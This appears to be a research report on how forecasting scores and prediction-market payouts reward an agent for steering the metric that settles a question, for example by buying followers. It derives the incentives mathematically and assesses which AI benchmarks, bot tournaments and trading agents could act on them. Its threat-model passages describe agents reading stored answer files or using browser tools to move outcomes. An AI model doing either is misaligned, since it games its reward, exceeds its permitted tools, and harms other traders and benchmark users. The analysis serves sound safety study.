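# Forecasting agents and the incentive to manipulate the metrics that settle their predictions

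## How forecasts are scored and questions resolved

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance, from 0% to 100%, that an event will happen by a stated date. People make these forecasts on tournament sites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, where accuracy earns points and sometimes prize money. They also forecast on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders buy and sell claims that pay out if the event happens. Daily volume on these markets sometimes exceeds $1 billion, according to *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

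Many of the questions concern numbers on web pages, such as an account's follower count, a song's place on a chart, or an AI model's rank on a leaderboard. Followers and plays can be bought, so a forecaster whose score depends on such a number can do well either by predicting it or by paying to change it.

### One question from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, forecasters predict whether account X will show at least 1,000,000 followers at noon on 31 December. On the evening of 30 December, the account has 994,000 and has been growing fast enough that an honest forecaster gives Yes a 60% chance.

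A usable question needs more text than that. The Polymarket Guide divides the usual rules into background, resolution criteria (what must happen for the question to resolve Yes), additional rules for odd cases, and a resolution source (the page, dataset or body whose published value decides the question). For account X, the source is the public profile page, and the criterion is a count of 1,000,000 or more. The additional rules must cover cases such as a suspended account or a page that shows "1M" when the exact count is 999,700.

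Solflare's *How many Followers will clavicular have this year?* is a similar real listing about an account on the streaming site Kick, with thresholds that include 300,000 and 350,000 followers. It resolves on the follower count shown on the public profile, in the most precise form available, at 11:59 PM Eastern time on 31 December 2026. The listing also names Social Blade, a site that tracks such counts, as a source. If Kick permanently suspends the account, the market resolves to the last fair price. If the account goes private and hides its followers, the market resolves to No.

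The invented question resolves on a snapshot, a single reading of the metric at noon on 31 December. Counts at any other time don't affect the result. If the page shows 1,001,200 at noon, the question resolves Yes. The platform then settles the question by fixing the outcome and awarding scores or paying money based on it. In a filing with the US derivatives regulator, Kalshi says that in its own markets trading closes first, then the exchange determines the value and the outcome, and finally it pays the holders.

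Later corrections to a metric generally do not change how a question resolved. Under Kalshi's *YOUTUBESUBS*, the contract terms for questions on YouTube subscriber counts, revisions after the contract expires do not affect the result. If the platform deleted 5,000 fake followers from account X after expiration, a contract on those terms would still have paid Yes.

### From outcome to score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast that account X's count will reach a million scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if it does and (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces scoring rules of this kind to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts.

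The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. With natural logarithms, a 60% forecast earns ln 0.60 = −0.51 on a Yes and ln 0.40 = −0.92 on a No. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score is 1. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

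Prediction markets reward forecasters with money through event contracts. An event contract is a tradable claim that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who thinks the event has a 60% chance and buys Yes at 50 cents expects to make 0.60 × $1.00 − $0.50 = $0.10 per contract. At 60 cents the expected profit is zero, which is why people read the price as a probability. The price is only an approximate guide, since a contract has one price for buyers and another for sellers. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, that these two prices can differ noticeably.

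Manipulating the outcome of a question can improve a forecaster's Brier score on that question by at most 1, but the profit from manipulating the outcome of a contract grows with the number of contracts held.

### Why proper scoring rules reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance of happening but is tempted to report 75%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) works through an example with these numbers. Reporting 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while reporting 75% gives 0.60 × 0.25² + 0.40 × 0.75² = 0.2625, which is worse.

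A little algebra gives the general case. Write q for what the forecaster believes and p for what the forecaster reports. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when p equals q, and for the 75% report it is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is the entire difference between the two scores above. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and changing the report cannot lower it.

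A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score is strictly proper. For account X, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% has an expected score of −0.673 when reporting 60% and −0.727 when reporting 75%. Traders in event contracts don't report a probability, but they have a similar incentive, since they expect to gain by buying at prices below their own probability and selling at prices above it.

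Platforms can lose this property by accident. Sempere and Lawsen found that Good Judgment Open weighted its Brier scores by the share of a question's life during which a forecaster had a live forecast, and measured that life only up to resolution. Early forecasts therefore counted in full if the question soon resolved Yes, but made up only part of the score if it ran on to a No. If an event had a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's run and no chance afterwards, a forecaster could expect a score of 0.168 from reporting 60% and a better (lower) score of 0.15 from claiming 75%.

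Prizes for the top few places have a similar effect. In the same authors' simulation of a five-question tournament against 30 others, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly and 16.2% of the time when distorting one answer. These flaws lead people to misstate what they believe, but they don't change the event itself.

The algebra above assumes that q stays fixed while the forecaster varies p. For Account X, that holds only if the forecaster cannot affect whether the count reaches a million. Oesterheld and colleagues identify this as an assumption of earlier work on scoring rules and relax it for one case, in which the forecast itself changes the event because people react to it. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) note that market designers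 also generally assume traders have no direct control over the outcome, yet a congressional staffer who knows how a vote will probably go may also be able to influence it. They add that traders sometimes have better information precisely because they may be able to influence the outcome.

A follower count is easier to manipulate than a vote in Congress, because people can change it without holding office. Once followers are for sale, the forecaster can choose the true probability, q, as well as the reported probability, p. The proof that honest reporting is best still holds, whatever q has become, but it gives the forecaster no reason to leave q unchanged.

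### Price manipulation, capture and outcome steering

Price manipulation means trading to distort a market's odds without changing the outcome. A rich trader might buy enough Yes contracts on account X to push the price from 60 cents to 80. The follower count does not move, so the trader has overpaid, unless other people mistake the price change for new information and buy at the higher price, or the trader wanted the headline odds for another purpose. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates this with a wealthy, biased trader among others who partly follow the market price, and examines when the distortion lasts. Most earlier research concluded that such manipulation need not reduce a market's accuracy, according to the literature review in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

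Another attack is to gain control of the people or the system that declares the result. In this case, the profile page shows 998,000 at noon, but the declared answer is still Yes. Polymarket has sent disputed results to UMA, an oracle (a service that reports real-world facts to a blockchain) whose token holders vote on the answer. In March 2025, a Polymarket question with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. Liu and colleagues report that it settled as Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Anyone who can bring about a false result can profit by buying the contracts that should lose for almost nothing once the true outcome is known, then being paid their full value.

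Outcome steering is acting on the world, or on a metric, so that a question resolves the way one has forecast or bet. Suppose the question is whether account X will have a million followers at noon. Someone who bet yes can buy the missing followers, so that the page really does show a million. The prediction market's price may have been fair throughout, and whoever declares the result declares it correctly. Rahman and colleagues note more generally that an oracle can faithfully report a source that someone has manipulated. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines very short contracts on an asset's price, where a trader who holds the contract trades the asset itself near settlement to move the price that determines the payout. The paper finds that this transfers money from ordinary traders to manipulators and makes the asset's own market price less informative.

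A forecaster can steer an outcome without faking anything. One who runs an advertising campaign that wins account X 6,000 real followers overnight has steered the outcome just as much as one who buys 6,000 bots, though probably at a very different price. Checking the declared result against its source will not expose either attack, because the result and the source agree. The rest of this report is about outcome steering, mainly of metrics that anyone can pay to move.

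### Questions that settle on online metrics

Such questions are common enough for exchanges to write standard terms for them. Kalshi's YouTube terms allow thresholds from 1,000 to 5 billion subscribers. Kalshi's *PERIODMEDIACONSUMPTION* covers streams, downloads, views, monthly listeners and subscriber counts on services that include Spotify, YouTube and Netflix. Questions can use running totals, such as all streams to date, or amounts per period, such as streams in a song's first week. Streams or sales that the platform later invalidates for fraud or bot activity do not count. To exclude them, however, the exchange relies on adjusted figures published before the expiration date, which is at most a week after the period ends.

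Some questions resolve on published rankings. Kalshi's *STREAMRANK* covers positions on charts from Spotify, Billboard, Amazon and the App Store. Kalshi warns traders that it settles Spotify questions using the charts on Spotify's website, not those in the mobile app. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* is about which language model ranks first on Chatbot Arena at 10:00 AM Eastern time on a given date. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes on their answers.

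Polymarket had listed a question of this type by 2022, when traders could bet on which of two cryptocurrency figures would have more Twitter followers on 12 February. Orrery's *Will Emin Gun Sirer or Do Kwon have more Twitter followers* preserves the listing. In a more recent market, traders could bet on which artist would have the most monthly Spotify listeners at noon Eastern time on 31 May 2026. The trading-data site Struct shows the rules. This market is almost the same as the invented question, except that it compares artists with each other instead of with a threshold.

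The amounts traded vary widely between markets. Struct's page for the Spotify market showed $379 of trading by 20 traders. The same page listed a market with $486,000 in volume on whether Elon Musk would post between 90 and 114 tweets from 11 to 13 May, an outcome Musk himself controls.

AI systems encounter these scores and payouts in three roles. Some are benchmark entrants, which answer a set of forecasting questions and which researchers rank by score. Developers train others to raise their forecasting scores, as in the proposals that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss for AI systems that only make predictions. Trading agents buy and sell event contracts, so their reward is money.

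## How scoring rewards a forecaster for moving the outcome

Suppose a forecaster can change q, the true probability that account X reaches a million followers, by buying followers for it. The forecaster's gain depends on the scoring rule and on whether the forecaster can still revise the forecast after the purchase. The calculations below leave out the cost of the followers, which a later section compares with the gain.

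### Moving the outcome toward an existing forecast

Suppose a tournament stops accepting forecasts a week before the question settles. Write r for the forecast on record at that point. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − q(2r − 1).

Raising q by an amount d therefore improves the expected score by d(2r − 1).

For example, a forecaster gives account X a 90% chance of reaching a million followers. The account's growth then slows and the true chance drops to 60%, so the forecaster's expected score is 0.33. Buying enough followers to bring the chance back to 90% improves the expected score to 0.09, a gain of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

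A forecaster who said 50% gains nothing by influencing the outcome, because the score will be 0.25 whatever happens. If the forecast was below 50%, the forecaster gains by making the event less likely. For any given forecast, each percentage point of probability shifted toward the favored outcome improves the expected score by the same amount, even when that outcome is already nearly certain.

A forecaster whose 90% forecast still matches the current probability has much less to gain. If r equals the current q and is above 50%, making the event certain improves the expected score by (1 − r)(2r − 1). The gain is 0.08 for a 90% forecast and peaks at 0.125 for a 75% forecast. Under the Brier score, the incentive to manipulate the outcome is strongest for forecasters who were confident and now look likely to be wrong.

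Under the logarithmic score, raising q by d improves the expected score by d × ln(r/(1 − r)). The forecaster who said 90% gains 0.3 × 2.20 = 0.66 from the same purchase, and a forecaster who said 50% again gains nothing. The multiplier grows without limit as r approaches 100%, whereas the Brier multiplier never exceeds 1. At a forecast of 99.9%, raising q by 0.3 improves the expected score by 2.07 under the logarithmic score and 0.30 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a confident forecaster has a strong reason to make the forecast come true.

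Someone who holds n Yes contracts on an event expects to receive n × q dollars, so raising q by d adds n × d dollars to the expected payout. With 10,000 contracts and d = 0.3, that is $3,000. The purchase price does not affect this gain because the money is already spent. Someone who holds n No contracts gains the same amount by lowering q by d.

### Steering first and forecasting afterwards

If the tournament is still open, the forecaster can buy the followers and then update the forecast. Reporting the new probability q honestly is again the best policy, and it gives an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Moving account X's chance from 60% to 95% cuts the expected score from 0.24 to 0.0475, an improvement of 0.1925. If the forecast had been fixed at 60%, the same purchase would have improved the score by only 0.07. The other 0.1225 comes from updating the forecast.

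The expected score, q(1 − q), is the same at 5% as at 95%, and it is zero at both 0% and 100%. The forecaster therefore has no reason to prefer Yes to No and can aim for whichever is easier to bring about. Buying followers for account X would make Yes more likely, but getting the platform to delete several thousand fake followers would be just as good for the score because it would make No more likely. A weak push toward the less likely outcome makes the score worse. Lowering the chance of Yes from 60% to 50%, for example, worsens the expected score to 0.25, and a downward push improves the score only if it takes the chance below 40%.

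Switching to another strictly proper scoring rule does not solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which implies that an honest forecaster's expected score under any such rule is a strictly convex function of the true probability. (This assumes higher scores are better, so the Brier score's sign must be reversed.) A strictly convex curve bends upward, so its highest point is at one end of the range, where the outcome is certain. The same upward bend makes every dishonest report score worse in expectation than the honest one, so any rule that strictly rewards honesty also gives the forecaster its best expected score when the outcome is certain. Under the logarithmic score, raising account X's true probability from 60% to 95% improves the honest forecaster's expected score from −0.673 to −0.199.

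Traders care which way the question resolves because contracts on the less likely outcome are cheaper. Suppose Yes contracts cost 60 cents and No contracts cost 40. A trader who raises the chance of Yes to 95% and buys Yes before the price changes expects to make 35 cents per contract. A trader who lowers it to 5% and buys No expects to make 55 cents. If both manipulations were equally difficult, a trader would prefer the second, while a Brier-scored forecaster would be indifferent.

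### When traders also vote on the outcome

In the cases so far, only one person could influence the outcome. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyzes a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, bet on an outcome and then decide it between them.

Alice and Bob each start with a private signal, 0 or 1, about the thing they will vote on. Alice trades first, in a market whose price starts at 0.5. Bob then trades with a known probability. Both then vote 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Anyone who traded votes to maximize profit, while Bob votes according to his signal if he didn't trade.

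The players trade with an automated market maker that uses a market scoring rule. It pays each trader the score of the price they leave behind minus the score of the price they found. Under the quadratic version, which is closely related to the Brier score, a trader makes money by moving the price closer to the eventual outcome.

The first lemma is that Alice does better by voting in the direction she traded, whatever Bob does. Suppose she moves the price from 0.5 to 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, she makes 0.1875 if the average vote is 1, loses 0.0625 if it is 0.5, and loses 0.3125 if it is 0. Her own vote shifts the average by 0.5, so voting up gains her 0.25 whichever way Bob votes and whatever her private signal is. This equals the gain of d(2r − 1) for a forecaster whose forecast is already on record, with d = 0.5 and r = 0.75.

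Bob can tell from the price how Alice will vote. Once he chooses his own vote, he knows the outcome and can move the price to it. Under the quadratic rule he earns the squared distance between Alice's price and the outcome. If she left the price at 0.70, voting with her takes the outcome to 1 and earns him 0.30² = 0.09, while voting against her takes it to 0.5 and earns him 0.20² = 0.04. Voting against her earns him more if her price is above 0.75 or below 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2.

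When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice moves the price exactly to one of these thresholds, which is as far as she can go while Bob is still willing to join her. Bob then pushes the price the rest of the way to 1 or 0, and both vote for that outcome. Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never need to communicate. Together they take as much profit from the market maker as they can, and Alice gets 75% of it under the quadratic rule and about 68% under the logarithmic one.

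When Bob is very unlikely to trade, Alice has to predict an honest vote. She sets the price at her true expectation of the average vote, and an observer can infer her signal from the price if her signal is informative about Bob's. Even then, she may vote against her own signal to match the vote she expects from Bob.

The informative equilibrium occurs only when Bob almost never trades. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples for the quadratic rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is favorable. The equilibrium switches from collusive to informative when the probability that Bob doesn't trade reaches about 95.4%, so a 5% chance that he trades is enough for collusion.

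If Bob does trade in the collusive equilibrium, the final price and the outcome are both 1, so the forecast is perfect. But the price reveals nothing about Bob's signal and very little about Alice's, and judging the market by accuracy alone would miss this.

In this deliberately simple game, each player controls half the outcome and voting is free. Chakraborty and Das sketch a version with extra voters who do not trade, and find that it still has two types of equilibrium. They also note similar incentives in Augur, a real prediction market platform where participants called reporters vote on how questions resolve and can bet on the same questions. For account X, by contrast, each "vote" is a follower that costs money, so a trader will buy followers only if the contracts are worth more than the followers cost.

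### Students who traded on the ratings they gave

Before they built this model, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues ran a real market in which traders helped set the outcome, described in *Instructor Rating Markets* (2013). In fall 2010 they opened markets on the instructors of ten classes at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. The markets ran for five periods of about two weeks each. At the end of each period, each class's students rated their instructor, and a share in that instructor paid the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Anyone at the institute could trade, including the students who gave the ratings.

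Participants traded in virtual currency, and the best performers in each period entered raffles for prizes of up to $150. Of 226 registered users, 198 made at least one trade, but the number of active traders fell from 117 in the first period to 33 in the last. Between 70 and 93 people gave ratings in each period. Several classes had only three to five raters, and the trading site showed how many ratings had gone into each result, so students could estimate how much their own rating would count.

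The prices predicted the ratings fairly well. The average price over the last four days explained 58% of the variation in ratings, compared with 48% for the instructor's previous rating. The new information came mostly from students in the class. When the price lay between the previous rating and the next one, they traded toward the next rating 53.5% of the time, compared with 47.7% for outsiders.

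Neither result rules out steering. A student who sells shares and then gives a low rating has also traded toward the next rating and made the price look predictive. A comparison with the university's end-of-semester evaluations is more useful, because market payouts didn't depend on them. For the seven computer science classes, average ratings in the last three periods correlated at 0.86 with the official evaluations. That is good evidence against widespread dishonest rating, although it comes from only seven classes, and an average over three periods could hide manipulation in one of them.

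Chakraborty and colleagues also looked for groups of raters who gave an instructor the same rating and each made at least 1,000 units of virtual currency on that instructor. In the one clear case, three students sold shares in a course, rated it low, and together made about 9,000 units. They controlled 20% of the rating, enough to move it by up to 20 points, and the course got its lowest rating of the semester. Pairs of raters made smaller amounts in several other markets, but it was unclear whether they had done so deliberately.

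The researchers were more surprised that manipulation was so rare than that it happened once. They suggest that students may not have noticed the opportunity, or may have cared more about giving honest feedback than about winning a prize. The prizes were also small and depended partly on luck, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the same students would have done for thousands of dollars. An AI system trained to raise its score might not favor honest feedback over a higher score.

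### Employees who bet on their own projects

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies markets where traders on both sides can influence the outcome. A company opens a market on whether a project will finish on time, and the employees who trade in it can also speed the project up or slow it down. Optimists buy contracts that pay if the project finishes on time, and pessimists buy contracts that pay if it finishes late. The paper proves that each trader then pushes the project toward the outcome they bet on.

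These efforts take resources and partly cancel out, so some of the work is wasted, but they rarely cancel completely. In the version with two equally risk-averse traders, the net push favors the less likely outcome. The optimist pushes harder when the market probability of success is below 50%, and the pessimist pushes harder when it is above 50%.

This happens because, in the model, a given amount of effort shifts the log-odds of success by the same amount whatever the starting probability. That shift changes the probability most when it is near 50%. A shift of 0.5 raises a 50% chance to about 62%, but a 10% chance only to about 15%. When success is unlikely, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects each unit of effort to raise the probability more.

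Two opposed traders can thus nudge an outcome toward 50%, whereas a lone forecaster with a Brier score has an incentive to move it away from 50%. The model also assumes that pushing the outcome up is as hard as pushing it down. This is doubtful for a follower count, because a trader can buy followers for account X but cannot so easily make real ones leave. If only the Yes side can easily move the count, the No side will offset little of that movement.

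Ottaviani and Sørensen offer no data on how often employees do this. They warn executives that a market on a project both gives them information about the project's chances of success and changes those chances.

### When the forecast itself moves the outcome

A forecaster can sometimes change an event just by publishing a forecast. A widely read prediction of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which raises prices. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

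Forecasters sometimes have motives outside the score for distorting a forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move an outdoor ceremony to a banquet hall if rain looks likely. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

The score alone can be motive enough, as Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability drifts toward whatever the forecaster reports. If the chance was originally q and the forecaster reports r, the new chance is

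αr + (1 − α)q,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much influence the forecast has. Chan proves that if α is above zero, no strictly proper scoring rule makes it optimal to report the original q, unless q is 50%, 0% or 100%. This remains true if the user audits the forecaster and imposes a penalty that grows with the size of the misreport, although larger penalties bring the best report closer to q.

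With the Brier score, no audits and α below 0.5, the best report is

r = q + α(2q − 1)/(2 − 4α),

capped at 0% and 100%. Take q = 0.6 and α = 0.4. The best report is 0.6 + 0.08/0.4 = 0.8, and publishing it raises the true chance to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. The forecaster has exaggerated, since even after the forecast has had its effect the chance is 68% and not 80%. The expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.232.

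Chan also considers events that become less predictable when a forecast is extreme, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because of a forecast that the candidate is certain to win. In that model, the forecaster scores better by moving the reported probability toward 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues allow the forecast to influence the event in almost any way. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches the probability that results from publishing it. In their example, an AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for an honest forecast of 60% and 0.09 for one of 10% or 90%. Among honest forecasts, the AI would therefore avoid 60%, but it would have no preference between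 10%, where the bank probably survives, and 90%, where it probably fails.

An AI that maximizes its score will usually not report a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring report almost never matches the resulting probability exactly, unless that report is at an extreme. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score and 948 randomly generated patterns of influence. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100.

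For yes-or-no questions, they show that a scoring rule can make this gap arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event, but no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even the yes-or-no rule is impractical, because it has to penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others.

Even a perfect version of that rule would not stop a forecaster from buying followers. The rule makes the forecast match the event's probability, and someone who buys followers for account X until the chance is 95% and then reports 95% already meets that condition. That forecast is honest by the standard that Oesterheld and colleagues use. It also gains far more than the exaggerated forecast in Chan's example (0.1925 compared with 0.008), because the forecaster does not have to give up accuracy to gain influence.

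The two kinds of influence also need different precautions. Keeping forecasts secret until a question settles prevents readers from reacting to them, but it doesn't stop the forecaster from buying followers.

### Does manipulation make markets more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulation can make a prediction market more accurate. They model a trader who wants the price itself to be high or low, perhaps to mislead policymakers who consult it. Better-informed traders can profit by betting against the manipulator, so information becomes more valuable to them. In their model, if other traders are uncertain what price the manipulator wants, greater variation in that target can make prices more accurate on average.

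*Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, explains how manipulators can improve market prices. If everyone else's trades stay the same, a manipulator who buys pushes the price up. But other traders respond to the possibility of manipulation by trading more and gathering more information, which makes the price more accurate on average across the manipulator's possible goals. The post concedes that this result is not guaranteed. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model in which manipulation can have lasting effects on prices, partly because traders learn from the price.

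The argument about manipulating prices does not carry over to manipulating outcomes. When a manipulator only pushes up the price of Yes on account X, informed traders can profit by selling, which brings the price back down. Now suppose the manipulator buys followers instead and raises the true chance from 60% to 95% while the price is still 60 cents. An informed trader who finds out profits by buying Yes, which moves the price toward 95 cents. The price becomes more accurate, but the bought followers remain, and the people who sold Yes at 60 cents lose money.

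Hanson and Oprea adapted a type of financial model that Kyle introduced in 1985. Chakraborty and Das note that in Kyle's model and its successors, traders cannot change the outcome, because it is determined outside the market.

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which paid according to whether the price of Bitcoin rose or fell, show how much this assumption matters. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* looks at cases in which traders gave one side a 90% to 100% chance just before the close. In normal periods that side lost 1% of the time. When an unusually large burst of Bitcoin trading pushed against it in the last ten seconds, it lost 34% of the time. The researchers could not observe anyone's intentions, so they inferred manipulation from the size and timing of the trades. Prices also partly reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the bursts did not reflect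 news about Bitcoin.

Hanson treats steering as a separate problem from price manipulation. In *Market Sabotage is Rare*, published on Overcoming Bias, he finds very few cases of people betting against a company's stock and then successfully sabotaging the company. He concludes that such schemes work only when one person can place the bet and do the damage alone, while feeling fairly safe from detection. He expects a substantial risk in prediction markets only for events much easier to influence than a company's stock price. A rise in a follower count is one such event, because anyone can pay for followers.

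## Which AI forecasters could act on that reward

An AI forecaster can steer the outcome of a question only if that outcome is still open and the forecaster has some way to affect it. It also needs a reward that depends on the outcome, such as a score, a prize or a profit. AI forecasters work in four main settings.

| Setting | Reward | What the agent can do | Outcome still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
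| Training on resolved questions | Forecasting score | Read the question and answer | No |
| Live benchmark that accepts only a probability | Place on a leaderboard | Submit a number, sometimes after searching the web | Yes |
| Live tournament for bots that browse | Leaderboard place and prize money | Search, open pages and sometimes operate a browser | Yes |
| Trading with real money | Profit | Trade, search and use any other tools the operator supplies | Yes |

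### Training on resolved questions

To train a model on its forecasting score, a developer has to know the answers. The quickest way to get them is to use questions that have already resolved and hide everything published after the forecast date from the model. Account X's follower count at noon on 31 December is then already fixed, and nothing the model does can change it.

Trading agents can also be run on past markets. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replays recorded prices and trades from four Kalshi events of January 2026, including one on the day's high temperature in New York. The agent starts each event with $1,000 and an instruction to maximize profit. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost $110.62 over the four events.

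An agent could cheat in this setting only by finding the recorded answer. Arora and Malpani store each event's result in a file beside its price data and give the agent a fixed set of commands for viewing the market and trading. An agent that bypassed those commands and read the file would make more money without affecting the outcome it was betting on, such as the temperature in New York.

A developer could instead wait for live questions to resolve and then train the model on them. If the model had moved an outcome toward its forecast, it would earn a better score, and the training would reinforce whatever it had done to move the outcome.

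### Benchmarks that accept only a probability

ForecastBench scores AI systems on live questions drawn from data sources such as Wikipedia and Yahoo Finance and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI led, and systems entered by xAI and Google DeepMind were also at that level.

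The comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, which the institute extrapolates to the present. *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An agent that cannot beat the market by predicting better has more to gain from influencing the outcome.

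ForecastBench accepts only probabilities, but that rule doesn't limit what entrants' systems can do. The institute lets entrants use tools and specially trained models, and Cassi's system writes its own search queries and retrieves current information. Searching doesn't affect the outcome being forecast, but an entrant could connect the same system to other tools that might, and still submit only a probability.

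*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that anyone can enter. Agents forecast Polymarket questions and lock in their answers before a deadline. The benchmark then reads the results from the blockchain system that Polymarket uses, so "no curator can manipulate resolution." This protects against someone declaring a false result, but if someone buys account X enough followers to meet a question's threshold, the blockchain will correctly record a Yes.

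Foresight Arena's Alpha Score is the Brier score of the market price at the deadline minus the agent's Brier score, so an agent that beats the market gets a positive number. If the agent reported p and the market price was b, then raising the true probability by d after the deadline adds 2d(p − b) to the expected Alpha Score. An agent that reported 80% when the market price was 60% gains 0.12 from a rise of 30 percentage points, while an agent that copied the market gains nothing from changing the probability.

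An agent that plans ahead can choose its forecast to fit the manipulation it intends to carry out. It could commit to 95% on account X while the market price is 60%, then buy enough followers to raise the true probability to 95%. Its expected Alpha Score would be (0.95 − 0.60)² = 0.1225, even though it knew no more than anyone else about how the account would grow on its own.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark from the University of Chicago, gathers news and market data on upcoming events and asks models for probabilities. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* quotes Boris Power, an OpenAI research head, calling it "the only benchmark that can't be hacked." The argument is that a model can't memorize outcomes that haven't happened yet. This addresses memorization, but somebody can still change an undecided outcome. A model that only receives articles and returns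 a number can influence the outcome only through people who read its forecast.

### Tournaments for bots that browse the web

Developers compete for $175,000 a year in Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a program that includes tournaments for forecasting bots. The main tournament runs three times a year with a $50,000 prize pool. Metaculus (2026) also runs a $1,000 tournament called MiniBench every two weeks, in which software writes and resolves the questions.

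The best bots now forecast almost as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the difference was 20 points. Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest mainly for people, though they cannot win prizes. On 20 August 2026, they held five of its top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

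Many of these bots have no way to affect an outcome. Metaculus gives its own bots a question, its resolution criteria and a summary of the news, and each bot replies with a forecast. But the developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, says the bot runs several web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will decide the questions, and processes those pages with GPT-5 or BrowserUse, a tool that lets a language model operate a web browser.

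The developer describes this browsing as research, and nothing suggests that the bot has used it for anything else. But software that can operate a browser can usually also click buttons and fill in forms. For a question about account X's follower count, the bot would already be on the profile page and could follow X if it were logged in. One more follower would hardly change a count near a million, but one vote or review could affect a small poll or the rating of a product with few reviews.

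The prizes give a developer little reason to influence the outcome of any one question. The spring tournament had 297 scored questions, so even a developer who won the entire $50,000 would have earned an average of about $168 per question. A question that decided first place could be worth more. Typical questions were also about events that are hard to influence, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

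### Agents that trade with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. The models had instructions to maximize profit and made their own decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting capital. They also traded on Polymarket for the last month, where they lost 1.1% on average.

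The models could spend up to 15% of an account on a single market. For a full account that is $1,500, which buys 2,500 Yes contracts at 60 cents each. Raising the chance of Yes by 30 percentage points would add $750 to the expected payout.

The models had this incentive but no obvious way to act on it. They could trade, search the web and keep notes, but the software rejected any attempt to use another tool. Their money also stayed in the trading accounts, so they could not have used it to buy followers.

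Zhang and colleagues write that live markets provide a ground truth that "cannot be gamed." That was roughly correct for these agents, but because their tools were restricted, not because the outcomes were beyond influence. The Kalshi list included contracts on Netflix rankings and on which language model would lead Chatbot Arena. In the Chatbot Arena contracts, a model could bet on its own developer's products. The agents could search all of Polymarket, so a similar agent with more tools could look for the outcomes that were easiest to influence.

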